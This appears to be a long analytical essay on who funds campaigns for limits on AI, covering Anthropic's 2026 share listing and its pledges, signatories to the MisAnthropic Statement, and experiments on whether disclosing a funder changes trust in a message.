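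Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants who read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured concern shortly after reading, so they cannot show how years of lobbying affect a legislator's priorities or a foundation's budget.

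Groups that worry about extinction increasingly talk about present harms too. The Center for AI Policy held briefings on AI in music and education, partly to meet staff who had never heard of it. The Future of Life Institute lists addiction, psychological harm to children, autonomous weapons and job losses on its website as harms that are already happening. It blames unregulated development for both these harms and the risk of losing control over superintelligence. This brings more money to campaigns on present harms, but it also gives a rich organisation more say over which harms get attention. Groups that have spent years on problems such as police use of facial recognition could still lose out if their issue is not on the list.

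### What would settle the question

Francis could investigate the NAACP because its records and those of the Garland Fund survive in archives. The equivalent records for the AI campaigns are private. Campaigns could publish their grant agreements, which would reveal any written conditions on what they ask for, but not informal pressure, such as a phone call from a worried donor.

Outsiders can also compare a group's aims before and after a large grant. CeSIA's December 2025 appeal is a useful starting point because CeSIA set out its aims there before receiving any of the money that Longview recommended. The appeal called for a UN resolution on red lines, a G7 commitment and common safety thresholds for AI companies. If CeSIA later dropped one of these aims, outsiders would need to check whether the money had arrived, who gave it, and whether diplomats had already rejected the idea.

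Only funders can supply the evidence on how they select groups. They could publish how many applications they received and funded, sorted by what the applicants wanted, without naming anyone. Suppose a funder received 40 applications from groups that wanted a ban and 40 from groups that wanted audits, and funded ten of the first and two of the second. If it had picked 12 of the 80 at random, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear only about one time in 40. The funder might still have a good explanation, such as better staff at the groups that wanted a ban. Figures from several funders would help to test that explanation, because the funders would be unlikely to share the same bias unless they also shared donors or advisers. The figures would still leave out groups that read a funder's list of exclusions and never applied, so researchers would have to ask those groups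 directly.

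## Does wealth from AI companies keep campaigners quiet?

A campaign group could drop a demand or go easy on a company in the hope of a grant it has neither applied for nor been offered. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 made this a practical worry because it made many of the company's founders and staff rich. Some of them share the campaigns' fears about AI and have promised to give much of the money away.

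### What the listing created

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. An Associated Press report on KSL, a Utah news site, values the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, which would mean they own shares worth about $20 billion each. The pledges are not legally binding. According to the same report, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

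Anthropic employees can also pledge shares to charity, and the company adds more. *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that about half of them take part. Early employees have described a match of three shares for every one they give, on up to half of their holding, while more recent hires get one for one. If an early employee with 1,000 shares pledged 500, charity would receive 2,000 shares, worth $166,000 at the offer price of $83.

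Anthropic itself has promised 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If the baseline were the listing value of $1.5 trillion, the board could add the first 2% when the company reached $2.25 trillion, and the fund would then be worth slightly more than double its original value.

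Anthropic says these commitments cover roughly 20% of its shares, or about $300 billion at the offer price. If that total includes the founders' pledges, the remaining $110 billion or so comes from employees' gifts and the company's matching shares.

| Source of money | Rough value at the offer price | Who chooses the recipients | What the public will be able to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each founder | The grants, if a founder uses a private foundation; much less if he or she uses a donor-advised fund |
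| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $110 billion | Each employee, usually by advising a donor-advised fund | Which charities the fund's sponsor supports, but not which employee asked |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | The company | Whatever the company or the recipients publish |

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. Unlike a private foundation, such a company does not have to publish a list of its grants.

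All these sums depend on the share price. Nine days after the listing, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that Anthropic's value had slipped from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day towards $1 trillion. At $1 trillion the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion. Before the listing, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* warned that employees might buy superyachts instead of malaria nets.

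Anthropic's staff could sell few of their shares in 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that they hold $232 billion of shares and reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. That would have released at most about $23 billion. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If the prospect of Anthropic money kept any campaigners quiet in November 2026, it did so before most of the money was available.

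### Who expects to receive it

Charities started preparing well before the listing. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* described philanthropies already talking to potential donors at AI companies. Coefficient Giving is best placed to attract such donors, since it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 and is close to the effective altruist circles from which Anthropic recruited many of its early staff. It said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work" when it raised its commitment to GiveWell in July 2026.

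Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that month that it might grow a lot, but that he did not expect it to be "overwhelmingly dominant". That is reassuring only if the other intermediaries have different donors and advisers. Coefficient Giving already has ties to Anthropic through its main donors' investment. If it also advises Anthropic's staff on their donations, a campaign that it turns down will have fewer separate funders to approach.

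Other intermediaries would handle the money without choosing causes. Daffy, which runs donor-advised funds, has a partnership with Anthropic. Its chief executive expects young AI workers to give faster than earlier generations did. Clients in effect pick the recipients, so Daffy has little reason to care whether a recipient criticises Anthropic.

Most of the charities KSL's report describes don't work on limits on AI. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, has stocked up on cheap mobile phones so it can pay more people. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks relationships with donors' advisers may matter more. He describes his approach as "gentle and slow and respectful". This is ordinary fundraising advice, but a group that had recently called its prospective donors' employer reckless would find it hard to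 follow.

The campaigns for limits would need only a tiny part of this money. They appear to have spent about $60 million in total since 2021, or $1 for every $1,900 the founders have pledged. But restrictions on lobbying make some of the money hard for them to get. Anthropic says that none of the equity in its fund will pay for lobbying or political giving, and many donor-advised funds will not support lobbying groups such as ControlAI's American arm. The founders' personal wealth is the most likely source of money for a group that lobbies for a treaty, so such a group would depend on the goodwill of seven people.

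A group could keep quiet without anyone threatening it. Suppose it spends $1 million a year and thinks it has a 10% chance of a $5 million grant from Anthropic's founders or staff. If signing a hostile statement about the company would cut that chance to 5%, signing would cost the group $250,000 on average, or three months of its budget, and add one name to the statement. This could deter the group even if it is wrong about how donors would react.

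### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a criticism of the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the nonprofit's 2023 one-sentence warning about extinction from AI.

The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, but has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and asks readers to reject the company's attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good".

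The Indian business newspaper Mint noted that in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The company's prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude model helps to build the next. The lobbying charge is more contested. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, but Anthropic publicly backed California's SB 53. Both could be true, because a company can push for a weaker bill and then support the result.

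About 90 people had signed by the day of publication. They included the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Several signatories usually oppose the campaigns for limits, such as Guillaume Verdon, who argues online for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Others came from companies with commercial interests in AI, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI.

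Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, said that other groups agreed with the statement in private but feared losing relationships or future funding. He was well placed to know, since his organisation was gathering the signatures. He also had a reason to prefer this explanation, because it lets him count groups that didn't sign as supporters. A group that stayed silent out of fear would also be afraid to confirm his account, so outsiders can learn little from the lack of public confirmation.

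Hendrycks has also had industry ties. In 2023 he became a safety adviser to xAI, an Anthropic competitor, for a token salary of one dollar. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and gave up his shares in 2024 after critics said that a California safety bill he supported could bring it business. The xAI salary gave him little financial motive, but ties to a rival could make someone more willing to speak out, just as Anthropic's money could keep groups quiet. The Center for AI Safety also received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. The money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and it did not stop the Center from publishing the statement.

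### Who signed and who paid them

The best-known signatures from campaigners are weaker evidence than they seem. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed, as did two of its senior staff. The institute relies on Vitalik Buterin's gift and refuses Anthropic's money, so signing did not put its funding at risk. If Hendrycks is right, this is the kind of group that would sign. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. His institute has had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Anthropic shareholder Jaan Tallinn gives, but a donor who wanted Anthropic left alone would be unlikely to choose a group that demands a worldwide halt.

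Signatures from groups that need money are more informative. Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy signed for ControlAI, whose only publicly known donor is Tallinn. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie signed for CeSIA, which was hoping for $2 million from donors advised by Longview Philanthropy. PauseAI was short of money, and its founder and chief executive both signed. The head of PauseAI US, a separate group, also signed.

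Several other groups had no leader on the list of signatories. *Follow the Power*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations for three of them: $516,000 for Encode, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. The table compares 11 groups, using the list as it stood on 18 November. It counts money from Tallinn and from Moskovitz's grantmaker, since staff donations had barely begun.

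| Group | Did a leader sign? | Known money from major Anthropic investors |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Little or none now; it lives on Buterin's gift |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Yes | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| ControlAI | Yes | Tallinn, amount not public |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Yes | About $17 million from Open Philanthropy, in 2016 and 2021 |
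| CeSIA | Yes | Unclear; Longview has not named the donors it would advise |
| PauseAI | Yes | Unclear |
| The Future Society | No | Unclear |
| Encode | No | $516,000 recommended in 2025 |
| AI Policy Institute | No | $1.635 million recommended in 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | No | More than $2 million recommended in 2025 |
| Safe AI Forum | No | $580,000 from Tallinn |

Leaders of three of the seven groups known to have money from these investors signed, compared with three of the other four. This fits Hendrycks's claim, but if signing had nothing to do with funding, a gap at least this large in that direction would still appear about one time in three. The gap also depends on CeSIA and PauseAI, the two signatories whose donors are unclear. If both turned out to have Tallinn's money, the figures would be five of nine and one of two, and the pattern would disappear.

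The choice of groups is also biased. Three of the five that did not sign are in the table because the newsletter Amuse on X looked for groups with Tallinn's money. It accused Tallinn's grantees of rushing to spread Jacob Coxon's warning when he resigned from Anthropic in September, which is almost the opposite of Hendrycks's accusation. According to the newsletter, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, shared Coxon's thread within 15 minutes. An employee of Coefficient Giving who works on AI safety did so about 12 minutes later.

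These posts are evidence against a general silence. People at two groups that did not sign, and at the intermediary best placed to advise Anthropic's staff, had publicly promoted a warning that Anthropic was gambling with people's lives. Signing a statement that condemned Anthropic alone might still have seemed riskier to them than promoting Coxon's accusations, which also covered OpenAI. The posts also date from September, when the listing was still two months away.

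Some of the harshest critics did not sign either. Coxon did not, though he spoke the next day at a protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, was also not on the list. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Both men spoke out, so a missing signature is a poor measure of self-censorship.

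### Other reasons not to sign

A campaigner could agree that Anthropic is dangerous and still think the statement unfair. The statement says that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but condemns only Anthropic, on the grounds that it alone presents itself as a safety company. Someone who thinks OpenAI is more reckless might not want to help it by damaging Anthropic shortly before its listing. Even Coxon answered "No, not yet" when Wired asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, according to Amuse on X.

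Signing would have been awkward for Encode, which campaigned for SB 53 alongside Anthropic, because the text accused the company of lobbying for self-serving regulation. The Safe AI Forum brings Chinese and Western scientists together and needs both sides to see it as neutral. Neutrality may also matter to The Future Society, which advises governments. Others may have disliked the pun in the title or not wanted to sign alongside people who want AI to go faster. Some may never have been invited.

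Fear of losing relationships with AI companies could explain research groups' silence better than money does. METR measures how well AI models perform long tasks, and it can learn more about a model if the developer gives it early access. Nobody from METR or Redwood Research signed the letter, but neither organisation campaigns for international limits, and both may avoid statements about individual companies. Still, losing access would harm an evaluator more immediately than losing a possible donation. An evaluator that judged a company leniently to keep its access would also be a more serious problem than a campaigner that declined to sign a letter.

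Public First Action, a pro-regulation election group, has the clearest financial tie to Anthropic, which has given it at least $40 million. Nobody on the list names Public First Action as an affiliation. The group has a much stronger reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic than a campaign that only hopes for a grant, though it probably sees the company as an ally anyway.

### Anthropic's answer

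Anthropic says it is still doing what it set out to do. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to start a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially. A spokesperson pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), published before the statement, that Anthropic had been calling for regulation for several years. Amodei has argued that if careful companies do not build the technology, it may end up in the hands of authoritarian governments.

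Amodei also promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to make its systems safe, whatever the business or political pressure. This is hard to reconcile with the removal of the pause commitment nine months earlier, and a future board could drop a promise made in a speech more easily than a written policy.

None of these answers addresses Hendrycks's claim, which is about what other groups expect Anthropic's founders and staff to do with their own money. There is some reason to think staff would tolerate criticism, or even pay for it. Amuse on X reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning within an hour and a half and put the chance of human extinction within the decade above 10%. An employee who believes that might well want to fund a campaign for a prohibition, even though it could reduce the value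 of her remaining shares. The sponsor of her donor-advised fund would normally sell the shares she had donated, after which their price would not affect that money.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that safety decisions that hurt profits would lower Anthropic's share price, giving investors a reason to press the company. Anthropic's founders and employees are investors as well as donors, so they may give generously to groups that warn about AI in general but less to groups that tell investors not to trust Anthropic.

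### What would test the claim

The lock-ups end in spring 2027, so the first large gifts could come that year. But the recipients' tax returns for 2027 may not appear until November 2028, and they will not name the donors, so outsiders will have to rely on what the intermediaries publish or on campaigns that choose to say which grants came from Anthropic's founders and staff.

With those records, a researcher could count how often each group criticised Anthropic before and after a grant. Suppose a group published 12 criticisms each of Anthropic and OpenAI in the year before, then five of Anthropic and 11 of OpenAI in the year after. The grant could explain the drop, but so could better conduct by Anthropic. If criticism of Anthropic fell by a similar amount among groups without the money, the company's conduct would be the likelier explanation, whereas if it held steady, the grant would be.

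Groups could also publish the offers they refuse. Campaigns that turn down money from Anthropic, as the Future of Life Institute does, could say whether they would also turn down gifts from Anthropic's founders and employees. Donors can reduce the fear of losing funding by paying several years' support upfront and without conditions, as Buterin did. A large grant to a group whose leader signed the MisAnthropic Statement would be the most persuasive evidence that critics can speak out without losing funding.

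Hendrycks's claim about November 2026 could be checked before any of this happens. He could publish how many groups he approached and how many gave fear of losing money or relationships as their reason, without naming the groups. He could also give the names in confidence to a journalist, who could ask each group whether his account is accurate.

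## Does knowing who paid change how a campaign is judged?

In most experiments so far, readers took little notice of a funder's name shown next to a message, while those who later learned that a group had misled them about its backers turned against it. This evidence only partly supports critics who publicise a campaign's donors and expect people to trust it less as a result. The experiments come from medicine and corporate lobbying, and no published one appears to have varied the funder behind a campaign for limits on AI.

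### Seeing the funder's name with the message

In surveys, people say they care a lot about who pays. Responsible Statecraft (2022), the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, read a poll that year as a clear signal that the public expects think tanks to name their donors. A Quincy Institute brief reports that the main reason people gave for distrusting experts was suspicion of a hidden agenda, followed closely by not knowing who funds them. However, the institute campaigns for donor disclosure, and people do not always act on principles they endorse in surveys.

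Doctors are a better test, because they know that drug companies pay for many of the trials they read about. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. Each summary named a large drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or mentioned no funder. The quality of the trial design also varied at random. Doctors had less confidence in the company-funded trials and were less willing to prescribe the drugs, whatever the quality of the trial. They had the most confidence in the NIH-funded trials, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

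Later trials in France and the Netherlands found almost no effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, asked 354 French general practitioners to rate their confidence in a real trial's conclusions from 0 to 10. Doctors who saw the company's name gave ratings 0.2 points higher than those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 lower to 1.0 higher. The study could detect only a big effect, so a fall of about half a point remains possible.

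In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. Those who read that a drug company had paid for the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, compared with 4.76 for those who didn't, a difference well within the range of chance. Yet the psychiatrists generally agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results, rating that statement 8.0 out of 10 on average.

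The most likely reason the results differ is that Kesselheim's doctors knew the study was about funding disclosure. They had learned this beforehand, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the New England Journal of Medicine's blog. The French and Dutch researchers hid their aim. Kesselheim's doctors also read three summaries each, which made it easier to compare funders.

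If that explanation is right, a line about donors at the bottom of a campaign's web page will probably have little effect on how readers judge the campaign. An accusation like David Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" is closer to Kesselheim's experiment, because it draws the audience's attention to the funding first.

Charles Cho and colleagues built websites for an invented group called Climate Clarity and showed them to more than 200 American students, according to DeSmog (2011), a website that tracks climate misinformation. Some versions copied real grassroots sites and others copied sites that question climate science. The pages named ExxonMobil, a charitable "Conservation Heritage Fund", public donations or no funder. The funder made no significant difference to what students believed, but the content did, even though students trusted the sceptical sites less.

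If Cho's team divided the students evenly, only about 50 saw each funder, too few to detect a modest effect. DeSmog also doubted that the word "ExxonMobil" meant much to students without the explanation and outrage that usually come with press reports of such funding.

### Finding out later

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) studied what happens when people learn who paid for a campaign after they have read its message. The participants were 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest who already favoured some government action, such as protecting wetlands. The students read a press release from a real group with a misleading name, such as the National Wetlands Coalition, which opposed limits on developing wetlands and had ExxonMobil as a sponsor. A week later they read a news story that exposed the group and its sponsor.

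The press release worked at first, lowering support for government action from 5.57 to 5.31 on a seven-point scale and raising the group's credibility from 4.78 to 5.15. After the exposure, support recovered to 5.52, but the group's credibility fell to 4.18, below where it had started. The sponsor's credibility also fell, from 5.26 to 4.63.

All the students read the exposure, so support may have recovered partly because the effect of the press release faded over the week. That fading cannot explain why the group ended up less credible than before the students had read anything from it. But the news story both named the group's sponsor and accused the group of deception, and no students learned the sponsor's name at the start. The idea that concealment does more damage than the funding itself therefore rests on comparing Pfau and colleagues' experiment with other researchers' experiments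 on different people.

The researchers also tested a warning by having 116 of the students read a general article about front groups a week before the press release. These students kept more of their support for government action than the others did (5.45 against 5.13), but thought no worse of the front group. Critics who warn the public about AI campaigns in general might similarly make people harder to persuade without changing their opinion of any particular group.

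Other experiments involve invented supporters as well as hidden money. *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) uses a Swiss case in which an agency recruited students to pose online as "critical citizens" and argue against a ban on signing bonuses and termination payments for senior executives. German business students who read about it trusted the organisation less than those who read a version with a genuine citizens' movement. Only 82 answers remained after the researchers' checks.

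In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) showed 2,353 people fake pro-Russian comments to measure how far the comments shifted their opinions. In a companion study, summarised by the University of Passau, a few such comments were enough to mislead readers about what the public thinks. Warnings helped only if they rebutted the same arguments readers were about to see, and even then not for long. Critics of the AI campaigns mostly complain about donors funding the work of real people, so these results have little bearing on those campaigns.

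| Experiment | Participants | When they learned about the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 US internists | With the message, knowing the study's aim | Less confidence in company-funded trials |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French GPs | With the message | 0.2 points higher out of 10, consistent with no effect |
| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 Dutch psychiatrists | With the message | 0.12 points lower out of 10, consistent with no effect |
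| Cho and colleagues | More than 200 US students | With the message | No significant difference |
| Pfau and colleagues | 204 US students | A week later, in a critical news story | Group's credibility fell 0.97 points out of 7 |
| Lock and Seele | 82 German students | In a description of the deception | Less trust than in a genuine movement |

### From companies to foundations

These results probably overstate how much harm a foundation's name would do. A drug company profits when doctors believe its trial, but most foundations that fund AI campaigns have nothing to sell. The doctors in Kesselheim's study even had more confidence in a trial that named the NIH as its funder than in one that named no funder. The campaigns also have less to hide than Pfau's front groups, because people can tell roughly what a group wants from a name like ControlAI or PauseAI.

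Tallinn is harder to place because he is both a philanthropist and an owner of about 1% of Anthropic. His name alone would mean nothing to most people. Hearing that he is an Anthropic shareholder might put them off, but hearing that a ban would probably cost him billions might reassure them. Whoever explains a donor to the audience therefore has a lot of influence over how they react, and a campaign that doesn't name its donors leaves the explaining to its critics. Journalists named Tallinn as a ControlAI donor before ControlAI did, so his case is closer to Pfau's experiment than to disclosure in a web page footnote.

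Some evidence suggests that openness helps. *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a review on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, cites studies in which patients trusted their doctor more after the doctor disclosed a conflict of interest. In *Navigating Hostility*, Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss (2025) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between organisations whose features the researchers vary. They report that donors dislike it when governments restrict a nonprofit, except when the nonprofit is transparent. Campaigns that White House officials attack are in a similar position, but legislators may react differently from donors.

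### ControlAI and the YouTube creators

ControlAI has paid YouTube creators to make videos about the danger of superintelligence. The videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration in 2025 had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million.

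Hank Green, who runs the popular channel SciShow, does not share the view of his sponsor, ControlAI. He told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions. He pointed to unsponsored interviews, including one with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction from AI. Viewers may still have taken the sponsored episode as an endorsement.

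YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion and shows a brief notice at the start of the video. The Philadelphia Inquirer does not describe the labels on ControlAI's videos or how viewers responded to them. View counts don't show how viewers responded either, because they would still include someone who noticed the sponsor and stopped believing the video.

Other funders attach looser conditions. The Frame Fellowship, the Berkeley programme for online creators, asked participants to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean job losses or extinction. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme and planned to spend $100,000 a month on it.

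The press coverage was more sceptical than Green was. The newspaper described the videos as part of an organised campaign with wealthy backers and noted that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. It also quoted Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit focused on fairness and accountability. She blamed the money on both sides for polarising the field and drawing attention away from civil rights, a complaint that would apply even if the videos were perfectly labelled.

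### After the accusations

Lawmakers kept meeting the campaigns after Sacks's attack in November 2025. ControlAI's American operation, with little more than one full-time employee, briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months ending around May 2026, according to lgonza. In Britain, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026, and about half of the politicians who did not already support it signed its statement after a meeting. These figures come from ControlAI and its supporters, and they are not broken down by month, so a temporary drop in meetings would not be visible.

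By the autumn, some campaigners had more requests than they could easily handle. According to thezvi, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went to Washington to meet one representative and ended up answering questions from about six. A Senate subcommittee also invited Daniel Kokotajlo to testify about rogue AI, though critics had already publicised that Tallinn funded his group.

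The lists of signatories also grew. The Global Call had a net gain of about 100 individuals between its launch and July 2026, which could hide some withdrawals. But critics had good reason to publicise the departure of any prominent signatory over the funding, so their silence is modest evidence that few left for that reason.

Changes in public opinion are harder to measure, because the polls used different questions. In the Future of Life Institute's poll of October 2025, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. In September 2026 the pollster David Shor reported that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The figures match by coincidence and do not show that opinion stayed the same.

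In another poll that autumn, nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The figure comes from a post by the betting site Polymarket, quoted by thezvi, that doesn't name the pollster or give the dates or question wording. Respondents might have chosen differently if the question had offered "keep the current pace", or had mentioned jobs or China. Even so, a majority that large is hard to reconcile with a collapse in support.

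The accusations may have reduced support for a slowdown even if polls show it rising, because the Hugging Face break-in in July and Coxon's resignation in September were pushing opinion the other way. Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week of September as in the whole previous year. If the accusations had cut support by five points while those events added 15, polls would still show a rise of ten.

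The accusations may also have done damage that polls do not measure. A small group can lose a donor who dislikes bad publicity, or lose its insurance, as the Midas Project did after reports of OpenAI's subpoena, even if no voters change their minds.

### An experiment on the same text

Shor found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI, even after his questions raised the risk from China. Researchers could test the funding charge similarly. They would show people the same red-lines text and vary only the funder: small public donations, a technology billionaire's foundation, or a shareholder in Anthropic. Half of each group would see the funder beside the text, and the other half would learn it a week later from a critical news story. A final group would never learn the funder and would read an unrelated article in the second week. This group would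 provide the comparison that Pfau's study lacked.

With seven groups, researchers would need about 1,500 people per group, or about 10,500 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% with no funder named to 55%. They should not tell participants that the study is about funding, because the doctors in Kesselheim's study behaved so differently from the French and Dutch ones. Asking participants to write to their representative, as well as asking whether they agree with the text, would show whether any loss of trust changes what they do.

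The effect on legislators needs a separate test. A campaign could randomly add a sentence naming its largest donor to half of its meeting requests to Britain's 650 MPs, then compare how many in each group accept. With 325 MPs in each group and about half of them accepting, the test would reliably detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more. ControlAI already has the staff and contacts to run the test, but it would first have to name its largest donor.
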